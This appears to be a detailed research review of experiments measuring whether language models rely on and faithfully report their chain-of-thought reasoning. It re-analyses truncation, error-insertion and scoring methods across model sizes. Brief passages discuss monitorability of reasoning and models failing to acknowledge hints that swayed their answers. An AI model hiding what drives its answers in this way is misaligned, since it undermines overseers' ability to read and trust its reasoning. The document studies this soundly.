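- FLAN-T5, with 77 million to 11.3 billion parameters, and the related 20-billion-parameter FLAN-UL2. These were fine-tuned to follow instructions on more than 1,800 language tasks, but not on human preferences.
- Pythia DPO, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. DPO stands for direct preference optimisation, a method of fine-tuning a model on pairs of answers that people have ranked.

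They call the agreement rate "unfaithfulness". For Pythia DPO, it fell as models grew to 1 billion parameters, then rose. For Llama 2, it rose with size from 7 billion parameters upwards. FLAN-T5 showed no clear trend until they added FLAN-UL2, which had a higher agreement rate. They reproduced the general pattern but found nothing special about 13 billion parameters.

Bentham and colleagues asked whether the smallest models gave consistent answers only because they favoured certain answer letters. Their conference slides give an example, a question about Huhulian televisions. A model answers D when D is 7.2 per cent, which is correct. When the options are reordered so that D is 4.67 per cent, it still answers D.

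One way to deal with this is to put the options in a different order for the run with a chain and the run without one, and count a match only if the model picks the same content. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* relied on this comparison in its first version, which reported that the change of order alone lowered agreement by as much as 73 percentage points. The published version moves it to an appendix, because it changes two things at once, the order and the chain. The appendix gives results for each question set, and averaging them over the eight sets gives the following:

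| Model | Agreement, same order | Agreement, different orders | Accuracy with chain, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 99% | 23% | 27% |
| Pythia DPO 160M | 99% | 23% | 24% |
| Pythia DPO 410M | 85% | 25% | 25% |
| Pythia DPO 1B | 36% | 24% | 24% |
| Pythia DPO 1.4B | 32% | 26% | 24% |
| Pythia DPO 2.8B | 29% | 25% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 48% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B | 60% | 53% | 53% |
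| Llama 2 70B | 65% | 62% | 62% |

Every Pythia model performs at about chance. When the options are in the same order with and without the chain of thought, the smallest model gives the same answer 99 per cent of the time and so appears to ignore its chain almost completely. The largest does so only 29 per cent of the time and appears to rely on its chain for most answers. When the order differs, every model gives the same answer about a quarter of the time, as it would by guessing at random. The fall from 99 to 29 per cent therefore reflects letter preferences rather than reasoning. The rising side of Pythia's V is hard to find in these results. It does appear if the options stay in the order in which the datasets list them, where average agreement rises from 24 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 30 per cent at 2.8 billion. But both models are guessing, so this rise isn't evidence about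 how they use their chains either.

TruthfulQA is an extreme example. In the version that Bentham and colleagues used, the correct option is always (A) unless someone shuffles the options. Pythia DPO 70M therefore scored 100 per cent without a chain in the original order and 26 per cent after shuffling. The 1-billion-parameter model's results are more misleading. In the original order, its accuracy rose from 10 per cent without a chain to 61 per cent with one, and 86 per cent of its answers changed. Its accuracy rose only because it picked (A) more often after writing some text, but the results make it look as if the model depends heavily on its reasoning and benefits from it. With shuffled options, its accuracy was 24 per cent without a chain and 21 per cent with one.

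Favourite letters also affect models that do much better than chance on other tasks, and they can decide more of a model's answers when the task is harder for it. On AQuA, where random guessing among five options gives 20 per cent, Llama 2 7B gave the same answer in 40 per cent of cases when the options kept the same order, but in only 23 per cent when the order changed. On ARC Easy, Llama 2 70B's agreement fell by just two points, from 91 to 89 per cent.

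Llama 2 70B also provides an imperfect check on the LogiQA calculation, because its accuracy on LogiQA was close to that of Lanham and colleagues' model (42 per cent without a chain and 40 per cent with one). Its answers with and without a chain differed on 41 per cent of questions when the answer options stayed in the same order and on 47 per cent when they didn't. A model that either knew the answer or guessed at random would have changed about 58 per cent of its answers. Llama 2 70B was therefore more consistent than such a model, but many of its answers still changed even though the chain didn't improve its accuracy.

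The FLAN-T5 results are less dependable. With the answer options in their original order, the models with 77 million, 2.85 billion and 11.3 billion parameters all have the same accuracy and the same agreement on ARC Easy, to two decimal places. On OpenBookQA, the 11.3-billion model without a chain of thought is right 74 per cent of the time in the original order and 26 per cent of the time after shuffling. Shuffling the options seems unlikely to cause such a large drop in a model of this quality, so the data may contain an error.

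### Addition has no letters

Bentham and colleagues also repeated the addition experiment, using 2,000 two-digit and 2,000 three-digit problems. Even a small model can do easy sums without written working, so if the model size that relies most on working depends on difficulty, it should be smaller for two-digit sums than for three-digit ones. They found no such shift. On both kinds of sum, Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter model had the lowest agreement between answers given with and without working.

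This is weak evidence against a shift, as they acknowledge. They had only three sizes to compare (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), because they couldn't reliably extract answers from Pythia DPO and FLAN-T5. If agreement is lowest at 13 billion, the true low point could be anywhere between 7 and 70 billion, and the experiment could miss a large shift within that range.

Addition avoids the problem of favourite letters, since the model has to write a number, but it makes the test more likely to overstate how much the model relies on its chain. Sixteen three-digit numbers add up to about 8,800 on average, and two failed attempts at such a sum will seldom give the same total. A model that can't do the sum with or without a chain will therefore change its answer almost every time and look almost completely reliant on the chain. Such pairs of wrong answers may explain part of the rise in change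 rates that Lanham and colleagues found on harder sums. A change from a wrong total to the right one is much better evidence that the chain mattered.

### What the normalised score measures

For multiple-choice questions, Bentham and colleagues' preferred remedy was to divide by a measure of letter preference. Let *U* be the share of questions on which the model picks the same letter with and without a chain. They then have the model answer twice without a chain, with the options shuffled in between, and let *N* be the share of questions on which it picks the same letter both times. Their normalised score is

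*U* / *N*

They describe it as comparing how often the answer changes with a chain to how often it would be expected to change from shuffling alone, but it is a ratio of agreement rates rather than change rates.

If a model always picks (A), both rates are 1 and so is the score. If it guesses at random from four options, both rates are 0.25 and the score is still 1. The formula therefore gives the intended score to models that can't do the task, and the V-shaped curve for Pythia DPO became much shallower.

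The normalised score was also closely correlated with accuracy. R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit to the other accounts for, was 0.74 between accuracy and the normalised score, compared with only 0.025 between accuracy and the raw agreement rate. Bentham and colleagues argue that this close correlation makes the score too crude to measure faithful reasoning, so they call it disguised accuracy.

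They didn't examine how the denominator depends on accuracy. The following analysis is this report's own, based on their appendix tables. A model that reliably answers correctly picks the same option after shuffling, so its letter changes whenever that option moves. With *K* options, the right answer keeps its letter one time in *K*. As a model approaches perfect accuracy, *U* approaches 1 and *N* approaches 1/*K*, so the normalised score approaches *K*. For four-option questions, the score should run from about 1 at chance to about 4 at perfect accuracy. The score isn't a proportion, and scores from sets with different numbers of options are not on the same scale.

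The relation is exact in a simple case. Suppose a model knows some answers, guesses the rest evenly, and never uses its chain. It agrees with itself on all the answers it knows and on one in *K* of its guesses. It also gets these same proportions right, so *U* equals its accuracy. Since *N* is 1/*K*, the normalised score is *K* times the accuracy. With four options, models with accuracies of 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent would score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The scores would correlate perfectly with accuracy, even though none of the models used its chain.

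Bentham and colleagues plot *N* but don't give its values in their tables, so we can only check this approximately. On ARC Easy, Llama 2 70B was right 93 per cent of the time without a chain. If its accuracy is the same after shuffling, it is right both times on at least 86 per cent of questions and repeats the letter on about a quarter of those. Depending on its answers to the rest, *N* is between 0.22 and 0.35. Its raw agreement was 0.91, which gives a normalised score between about 2.6 and 4.2. Pythia DPO 70M, which had a raw agreement of 0.99 there and a strong letter preference, should score about 1. The normalised score is supposed to measure unfaithfulness, but it is around three or four times as high for the model that gets nearly everything right as for the one that repeats a letter.

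We can estimate how much of the 0.74 this could explain using the 72 results for Pythia DPO and Llama 2 with the options in the same order. For these, R² between accuracy with a chain and raw agreement is 0.02, close to the published 0.025. If we give every Pythia result the ideal score of 1 and multiply every Llama 2 agreement rate by the number of options, R² rises to 0.89. So the expected behaviour of the formula is enough to produce a stronger correlation than the one reported.

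Most of the relation between accuracy and the normalised score comes from the agreement rate in the numerator. The denominator alone gives an R² of only about 0.25, if we set the numerator to 1 for every model and assume that Pythia repeats an answer letter after shuffling as often as it does after writing a chain of thought. For Llama 2 alone, the R² between accuracy and raw agreement is 0.87. The pooled R² is close to zero because the Pythia results all have about the same accuracy but agreement rates from 20 to 100 per cent. Bentham and colleagues also report an R² of 0.862 for agreement with different option orders, a measure that has no denominator.

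Their main conclusion therefore still holds, but the comparison with different option orders supports it better than the 0.74 does. In the table above, average agreement with different orders is within four percentage points of accuracy for every model, and within about one point for every Llama 2 model. The chains may still have had an effect, because averages hide differences between tasks. On AQuA, Llama 2 70B's accuracy rose from 23 to 38 per cent with a chain. But the models' average agreement could have been predicted closely from their average accuracies alone.

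How much the score's relation with accuracy undermines it depends on what the score is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure reliance, we should expect some relation, because a model that can answer directly has less need of its chain of thought. Bentham and colleagues suggest that more capable models may have absorbed the information in the steps into their parameters, so they can use it without writing it down. They propose to test this by finding where a model stores each step and editing it there. If the score is meant to measure faithfulness, the relation is much harder to defend, since it would mean that a model's explanations become less truthful whenever it gets more answers right. Bentham and colleagues reject that inference. For models that do no better than chance, they ask in their slides whether faithfulness matters at all. It might matter to someone who wants to know why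 a model fails, but researchers can't use a change rate to explain the failure until they have ruled out guessing and a preference for certain answer letters.

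## Do larger models rely less on their reasoning when the steps are needed?

Lanham and colleagues found that models above 13 billion parameters relied less on their reasoning as they got larger, but mostly on questions that the largest model could often answer without writing out steps. On such questions, the reasoning may only accompany an answer the model would have known anyway. The same trend may not appear on tasks where the reasoning is needed, meaning that the model can't reach the answer without writing the steps.

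### Why some tasks need written steps

The language models in these experiments are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. One run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token, which is a word or part of a word. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed, so the number of layers limits how many operations a pass can do in sequence, each using the result of the one before. A longer question gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers.

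Suppose someone repeatedly swaps the contents of some boxes, and the model has to say where everything ends up. The effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it. A model could combine neighbouring swaps in parallel and then combine the results, which reduces eight swaps to three rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same. If the model writes down the arrangement after each swap, it can read that arrangement in the next pass and use all its layers again for the next swap.

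Li, Liu and colleagues proved a version of this argument in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). A transformer of fixed depth can work out the combined effect of any number of rearrangements of five objects if it writes enough steps, but not if it has to answer directly. The proof that it cannot do this directly assumes a widely believed conjecture about circuits. In their experiments, small transformers without written steps mostly scored about 20 per cent, the score expected from guessing one of five numbers.

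*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how the number of steps a model can track without a chain of thought grows with depth. The researchers trained small transformers to combine sequences of rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible results. Without a chain, a model with two layers could track about the first 8 rearrangements, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight layers about 110. Models that wrote every intermediate result were right at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler, accuracy fell to about one in 60, which is chance. Writing only some of the intermediate results didn't help.

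The proof concerns lists that can grow without limit, so it doesn't show that a model needs a chain for any particular short list. It also depends on the number of objects. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, illustrate the hard case with five balls. The rearrangements of four objects form a solvable group, and fixed-depth circuits can handle lists of any length for such groups, a result restated in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025). But even when one pass could be enough, a model may not learn to do the task that way. On one solvable group, He and colleagues' models reached only about 25 per cent accuracy on sequences of 128 without a chain. Researchers therefore have to test whether a given model needs its chain.

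### Tracking four boxes

In the October preprint *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) ran such an experiment. Each problem put the letters A to D in boxes 1 to 4 and listed 2, 4, 8, 12, 16 or 24 swaps, with 300 problems of each length. Each model wrote the full arrangement after every swap and then gave the final one. Xin also had each model answer without writing any steps.

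To test reliance, Xin replaced the arrangement at one step with a wrong one and had the model continue from there. The wrong arrangement was still valid, meaning each letter appeared exactly once. An invented problem with four swaps shows how this works. ABCD means A is in box 1, B in box 2, and so on.

| Boxes swapped | Original chain | Chain with one step replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ABCD | ABCD |
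| 1 and 2 | BACD | BACD |
| 2 and 3 | BCAD | CDAB (the edit) |
| 1 and 4 | DCAB | BDAC |
| 3 and 4 | DCBA | BDCA |

A model that follows the edit ends with BDCA. If it returns to the true sequence and ends with DCBA, Xin counts that as a repair. Any of the other 22 arrangements is another wrong answer. The follows-edit rate is the share of edited chains in which both the continuation and the answer follow from the wrong arrangement.

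This scoring avoids two problems with the earlier tests. First, swaps are reversible, so two different arrangements never lead to the same final one. In the television problem, a model could carry an inserted mistake forward and still choose the original option. Second, guessing lowers the score instead of raising it. A model that picks an arrangement at random will change its answer nearly every time, but it will pick the one that follows from the edit only about once in 24 attempts.

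Xin tested 25 open models. Ten were Qwen3 models, in five sizes, each tested before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. The rest were three Gemma 3 models, three Llama 3 models, OLMo 2 at eight stages of its training, and a compressed copy of one Qwen3 model. The OLMo 2 models never learned the task well enough for their results to show much about reliance. The table shows the main results for the other models, except the base models and the compressed copy.

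| Model | Parameters (billions) | Steps correct up to the edit position | Correct with chain, 24 swaps | Correct without chain, 2 swaps | Follows edit | Follows edit when the earlier steps were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 | 23% | 3% | 9% | 18% | 44% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 | 93% | 45% | 23% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 4 | 96% | 85% | 46% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 89% | 69% | 45% | 94% | 94% |
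| Qwen3 | 14 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 40% | 4% | 11% | 27% | 49% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 94% | 30% | 20% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 100% | 98% | 43% | 98% | 98% |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 15% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 14% |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 54% | 1% | 0% | 29% | 43% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 85% | 42% | 27% | 73% | 76% |

The follows-edit rate rises with size in every family. It also rises in the Qwen3 base models, from 16 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 97 per cent at 14 billion. This is the opposite of the trend Lanham and colleagues found. Xin's comparison also gives little support to their suggestion that models without fine-tuning on human feedback might rely more on their chains of thought. When the earlier steps were correct, the follows-edit rates of the base and post-trained Qwen3 models differed by no more than three percentage points at 4 billion parameters and above. At 1.7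 billion, the base model followed far fewer edits, but it was also much worse at the task.

The models needed their chains on problems with four or more swaps. Xin calls a model capable if at least half of its chains are correct up to the edit position, and 12 models in these three families qualify. Without a chain, these 12 were right on an average of 4.1 per cent of those problems, about the same as the 4.2 per cent expected from choosing randomly among 24 arrangements. Every problem has an even number of swaps, which can reach only 12 of the 24 arrangements, so guessing among those 12 would have been right about twice as often.

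He and colleagues found the same need for a chain in larger models, on a task that is harder even when the steps are written out. They asked Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to track an object through 4 to 16 rotations, with 60 possible orientations. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 62 per cent of the four-rotation problems. Without a chain, or with filler in its place, no model exceeded 3 per cent at any number of rotations. The models did equally badly on versions that a single pass could solve in principle, so their failure reflects what they had learned as well as the theoretical limit.

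### Does size matter beyond capability?

Across all 25 models, the follows-edit rate has a correlation of 0.99 with the share of chains that were correct up to the edit position. Xin points out that this could arise mechanically, because a model that can't track the boxes can't carry an edit forward either. Xin therefore counted only the problems on which the model's own steps were correct up to that position. Among the 12 capable models, the follows-edit rate still rose with size (Spearman correlation 0.80). Xin concludes that a small model's answer depends less on its steps than a large model's does, even when the small model gets those steps right.

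The conclusion doesn't follow, because the control ensures only that the model could do the steps before the edit. To follow the edit, the model must also do every later step correctly. Suppose two models rely entirely on the last arrangement they see, and ten swaps remain. If one model applies each swap correctly 99 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent, the first will follow the edit to the end in 90 per cent of cases and the second in 35 per cent, even though they rely on their chains equally.

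The small models' errors point to the same explanation. The smallest Qwen3 base model followed the edit in 16 per cent of cases, returned to the true sequence in 4 per cent, and ended in an arrangement that matched neither in 77 per cent. A model that ignored the edit because it already had the answer would have returned to the true sequence, but no model did so in more than 6 per cent of cases. Small models seem to have lost track of the boxes after the edit, as they often did without one.

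Xin's figures allow a rough check. Accuracy on complete chains of 24 swaps is a better indicator of whether a model can carry out a long series of steps. Among the 12 capable models, this accuracy has a correlation of 0.91 with the controlled follows-edit rate, compared with 0.80 for size. If we hold accuracy constant, the correlation with size falls to about 0.34, which could easily be chance with only 12 models. For example, Llama 3 8B and the post-trained Qwen3 1.7B are about equally accurate on 24 swaps (42 and 45 per cent), but the Llama model is nearly five times as large and follows the edit less often (76 against 86 per cent).

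This check may also remove some real differences in reliance. A model that often misreads its previous line will make more mistakes with or without an edit, and we can't tell from the outside whether it misread the line or read it correctly and then swapped the wrong letters. A better control would give each model the correct arrangement at the same step and measure how often it completes the remaining swaps. If a small model did so 40 per cent of the time and followed 40 per cent of the edits, we would have no reason to think it relied on its steps less than a large model. Until someone makes that comparison, Xin's results support a link between reliance and capability, but not a separate effect of size.

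### What happens at two swaps?

In Xin's experiment, models could partly solve only the two-swap problems without a chain. The post-trained Qwen3 models' accuracy on these problems without one rose from 9 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 58 per cent at 14 billion. Xin therefore expects reliance on short chains to fall eventually, as larger models learn to do without them.

The published follows-edit rates combine all six problem lengths, but the largest model's rate is so high overall that it must be high at every length. The post-trained Qwen3 14B followed 99.6 per cent of the 1,800 edits, so it failed to follow seven or eight. Even if all of these were among the 300 two-swap problems, it followed at least 97 per cent of the edits there, although it could solve 58 per cent of two-swap problems with no chain. So the fall that Xin expects hasn't begun in this model.

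A truncation test on the same problems would give a very different score. Qwen3 14B gets almost every two-swap problem right with its chain and about 42 per cent wrong without one, so removing the whole chain would change about 42 per cent of its answers. If a larger model could solve 90 per cent of these problems without a chain, removing the chain would change only about 10 per cent of its answers, even if that model still followed every edit.

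The two scores can move in opposite directions because a model may be able to do without its chain of thought and still use it. Truncation removes the steps, so the score depends on whether the model can answer without them. Xin's edit leaves a complete arrangement in the text, and the easiest way to continue is to apply the next swap to it. To avoid following the edit, the model would have to recompute the true arrangement from the start and use that instead. Qwen3 14B can often do this calculation for two swaps, but it almost never uses the result to override what is written.

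### Mathematics lies in between

Box tracking is an artificial task that a model cannot shorten or answer from memory. Mathematics problems vary more. Some need a long calculation, but a large model may answer others directly or recover from a missing step.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted two of the tests to 250 grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. They divided each chain into three equal parts, removed one, and measured how much accuracy fell. The original truncation test instead removes everything after the cut and counts how often the answer changes.

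Larger models depended less on the end of the chain. In English, with the last third removed, the Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs lost 51 per cent of their accuracy at 7 billion parameters, 38 per cent at 14 billion and 27 per cent at 32 billion. The corresponding Llama models lost 70 per cent at 8 billion and 23 per cent at 70 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models may have memorised the answers or may be better at completing the reasoning internally.

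Another possibility is that larger models reach the answer earlier in the chain. Zhao and colleagues report that larger models were more sensitive to changes in earlier steps, which suggests that reliance shifted towards the start of the chain, whether or not it also fell overall. He and colleagues compared accuracy after truncation with how often the remaining text already contained the answer. On problems from the 2024 AIME competition, Qwen3 32B was right 13, 33 and 60 per cent of the time with a quarter, half and three quarters of its chain left. The remaining text already contained the answer in 16, 38 and 68 per cent of cases. If a model has stated its answer two thirds of the way through, removing the rest will have little effect on accuracy, however much the model relied on the earlier steps.

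In their other test, Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of the chain and checked whether the model repeated it as its answer. This result depends on the language as well as on size:

| Model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | Repeats the wrong number, English | Repeats the wrong number, Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen 7B | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen 14B | 26% | 59% |
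| Qwen 32B | 12% | 60% |
| Llama 8B | 52% | 33% |
| Llama 70B | 24% | 53% |

The larger models mostly resisted the wrong number in English, but in Swahili they repeated it more often than the smallest models did. The problems are the same but much harder for these models in Swahili. With its original chains, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved more than 90 per cent of them in English and just under half in Swahili. Here too, the direction of the size trend therefore seems to depend on how hard the problems are for the model. The low Swahili figures for the smallest models need caution, because those models could hardly do the task; the 7-billion-parameter model solved only about one problem in 20.

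Two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, don't fit this pattern. In English they lost 79 and 86 per cent of their accuracy when the last third of the chain was missing, but repeated the wrong number only 7 and 2 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the problems during training. That might explain why they rarely repeated the wrong number, but a model that had memorised the answers should also have lost less accuracy when the ending was missing.

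On the harder problems of MATH-500, He and colleagues replaced the entire chain with filler in four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy without the chain ranged from 13 to 33 per cent and was highest for the largest model. Replacing the chain lowered each model's accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points. Larger models solved more problems directly, but with a chain they also solved problems that smaller models couldn't solve at all, so this loss hardly changed with model size.

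### Which trend belongs to which task

Larger models most clearly rely less on their reasoning when questions mainly require recall. Boppana and colleagues repeated their probe experiment on MMLU-Redux with smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The larger the model, the more accurately a probe could predict its final answer at the start of the chain. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. The researchers left out GPQA-Diamond because it was too hard for the smaller models, whose answers collapsed onto particular options, so they couldn't test whether the trend changes on harder questions.

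On serial tasks that none of the models can do without a chain of thought, more capable models rely on the chain more, until reliance reaches its maximum. Competition mathematics is a mixed case, because a larger model can answer some problems without a chain but needs one to solve others. The trend with model size on one kind of task therefore doesn't predict the trend on another. Even on the same task, the trend may depend on whether researchers remove the steps or change them.

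Xin sees a similar division in *MonitorBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Wang, Sun and colleagues. It measures monitorability, or how well someone reading the chain can tell what drove the model's decision. Xin reports that more capable models tended to be less monitorable, but that monitorability was higher when the decisive factors shaped the intermediate reasoning and not just the final answer. This fits the idea that reasoning is more informative when it is needed, but monitorability is closer to faithfulness than to reliance.

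Whether models mention what influenced their answers doesn't seem to depend much on their size. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) compared how often 12 reasoning models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. Size explained only 7 per cent of the variation, and two models with 32 billion parameters acknowledged the hints 56 and 81 per cent of the time. So even if larger models use their written steps more consistently on serial tasks, we can't infer that they are more likely to mention what influenced them.

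As models improve, they can also carry out more reasoning steps without writing them down. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested how many planning steps a model could learn to carry out in one forward pass when its training examples gave only the final answers. The task was to find paths through a network. Very small transformers managed three steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B managed five, and GPT-5.4 managed seven after seeing a few examples in its prompt. That is slow progress for such a large increase in scale, but a task that requires a chain of thought today may not require one from a later model.

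Xin's experiment is the only one of these in which every intermediate state and every consequence of an edit is known exactly. But its largest model has 14 billion parameters, and Xin switched off Qwen3's thinking mode. So it doesn't show whether much larger models, or models trained to write long chains and check their own work, would follow a wrong arrangement as readily.

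## Does an inserted mistake test the same thing on easy and hard problems?

An inserted mistake tests different things on easy and hard problems. On an easy problem, most models could carry the mistake through to the final answer, so the result depends mainly on whether they correct it. On a hard problem, a model may be unable to correct the mistake, and may also make unrelated errors later.

### What a model can do with a mistake

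In one grade-school problem, Patricia has 60 dollars, three times as much as Jethro, and Carmen needs 7 dollars more to have twice as much as Jethro. Carmen therefore has 40 − 7 = 33 dollars, and the three have 113 dollars in total. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) gave models a partial solution containing the line "40 − 7 = 89" and had them finish it.

Gemini 3 Flash corrected the mistake openly: it called the 89 a typo, recalculated, and answered 113. Mistral Large worked out 33 again and answered 113 without mentioning the 89. The remaining possibility is that a model propagates the error, as GPT-4o-mini did on a different problem when it accepted that 42 + 14 = 54, halved the 54, and answered 27 instead of 28.

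The original test would score both kinds of repair as if the model had ignored its chain. This is clearly wrong for Gemini 3 Flash, which couldn't have named the mistake without using the chain. It is probably wrong for Mistral Large too, because it began by proposing to review the partial solution and correct any mistakes, and it didn't do this when the partial solution was correct.

Whether a model repairs a mistake openly or silently matters for faithfulness. An open correction lets a reader see why the answer is 113, but after a silent one the text contains both 89 and 33 and doesn't explain the switch. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls a model's silent correction of its own mistake a restoration error. A search of models' unedited reasoning found none, except where the model had probably seen the question in training. Silent repair may therefore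 be much more common in these tests than in ordinary use.

Whether a model repairs a mistake also depends on the mistake and its context. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that models recovered more often when the error was larger, when they had more reason to expect an error, and when the earlier text contained more evidence for the correct value. But these factors moved the rates of faithful and unfaithful recovery in opposite directions, so a single overall recovery rate can hide both changes.

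### More propagation on harder questions

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, counted the three outcomes on questions of different difficulty from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (tasks that earlier language models did badly on). Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, and they kept only the 7,691 questions that it initially answered correctly in at least three steps.

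They then altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the chain, discarded everything after it, and had the model continue. On GSM8K they made numerical errors by changing a number or swapping an operation, such as plus for minus. On the other two sets they made five kinds of text error, such as confidently asserting a wrong option, ruling out the right one, or contradicting a premise. This produced 21,238 classifiable continuations. They repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

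| Model | Questions | Accuracy before the edit | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 65.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 5.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | MMLU | 52.4% | 2.7% |
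| Distilled Qwen 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the chain goes from "decorative" to "load-bearing" as questions get harder for the model. They limit this claim to how much the model relies on the chain, and say that their test doesn't rule out faithful chains on easy questions.

The comparison between the three sets can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of error type, because only GSM8K had numerical errors. Jia and Mu therefore added text errors to GSM8K chains and numerical errors to some of the harder tasks. The table shows Gemma's results on GSM8K and on multistep arithmetic, a BIG-Bench Hard task.

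| Kind of error | Propagation on GSM8K | Propagation on multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text | 6.5% | 18.6% |

On GSM8K, text errors propagated almost as rarely as numerical errors, so the use of numerical errors doesn't explain its low rate. But on hard arithmetic, the rates for the two kinds of error differed by 46 percentage points. The rates for text errors on GSM8K and hard arithmetic differed by only 12 points, and both were below the MMLU average.

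This is hard to reconcile with the paper's headline statistic. Jia and Mu fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations and attributed 98.8 per cent of the deviance it explained to difficulty, 0.8 per cent to the kind of error and 0.4 per cent to their interaction. Deviance measures how badly a statistical model's predicted probabilities fit the outcomes. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the regression explains only about 11 per cent of the total deviance.

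The way Jia and Mu set up the regression also favours difficulty. They placed multistep arithmetic in its own level at the top of the difficulty scale, and that level contains only numerical errors, so some of the effect attributed to difficulty can come from the kind of error. Numerical errors also propagated less than text errors on GSM8K and two other tasks, which partly cancels out their large effect on arithmetic in the average. When Jia and Mu pooled all of BIG-Bench Hard into one level, difficulty still had a share of 97.1 per cent. The cell-by-cell results are more informative, and they suggest that a mistake propagates most when the task is hard and the mistake interferes with the calculation the task requires.

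### Can the labels be trusted?

Jia and Mu used Claude Haiku to classify continuations that a simple keyword rule couldn't classify. Whether it labelled a repair silent or open depended heavily on the prompt. Among the continuations that didn't propagate the mistake, the share labelled silent ranged from 4 to 89 per cent across four versions of the prompt.

Two people then labelled 500 continuations independently, without seeing the earlier labels. They agreed with each other in every case on whether the mistake had propagated, but this was easy to judge because their instructions defined propagation as a wrong final answer. They matched the published labels on propagation in 96 per cent of cases, but in only 76 per cent when distinguishing all three outcomes. Of 119 continuations that the paper had labelled as open correction, they labelled 86 as silent. The published figure of 36.3 per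 cent open correction on MMLU is therefore probably much too high.

A more serious problem with the propagation rate on BIG-Bench Hard is that the software misread some answers, usually by picking up a stray letter "A" from the text. The annotators found that 14 of 35 continuations labelled as propagating the mistake had reached the right answer. If only 60 per cent of the labelled cases are real, the rate falls from 40.9 per cent to about 25 per cent, close to MMLU's 22.3. In a small random sample, the annotators found wrong answers in 6 of 25 continuations on BIG-Bench Hard and 4 of 27 on MMLU, a difference that could easily be chance.

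Jia and Mu acknowledge this and treat the comparison within MMLU as their cleanest evidence. All MMLU subjects share a four-option format and the same kinds of error, but propagation ranged from 7.5 per cent on high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent on global facts. The multistep arithmetic results should also be safe from misreading, because the answers are whole numbers.

### Would the model have failed anyway?

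A wrong answer after an edit may not be caused by the edit. On a hard question, the model's first correct answer may have been partly luck, and a new attempt may fail. Jia and Mu report no control in which they cut the chain at the same point but left the remaining text unchanged.

That control alone wouldn't be enough, because they used greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable next token. Given its own unaltered text, the model should write the same continuation again and reach the same correct answer. The control would show almost no failures, even on questions where a very small change to the text would lead the model to a wrong answer. A better control would make a harmless change, such as rewording the step, or sample several continuations at random.

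We can estimate how much luck might matter by considering two extremes. If a model had the same chance of getting each question in a set right, equal to its accuracy on the set, selecting the questions it got right once wouldn't improve its chances on a new attempt. Gemma would then fail on about 14 per cent of the selected GSM8K questions, 25 per cent of those from MMLU and 42 per cent of those from BIG-Bench Hard. If it instead always got some questions right and always got the rest wrong, it would never fail on the selected ones. The true failure rate on each set must lie between these extremes, and all three of Gemma's propagation rates also fall within these ranges.

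The comparison within MMLU has the same weakness. Across 16 subjects for which Jia and Mu list both figures, the propagation rate correlates at 0.96 with the model's original error rate. The two rates are also similar in size, averaging 28 and 32 per cent respectively. In high-school psychology, Gemma got 7 per cent of questions wrong originally and 7.5 per cent wrong after the edits. Luck would produce the same pattern across subjects. The mistakes may still have had an effect, because the assumption that all questions are equally uncertain is surely false.

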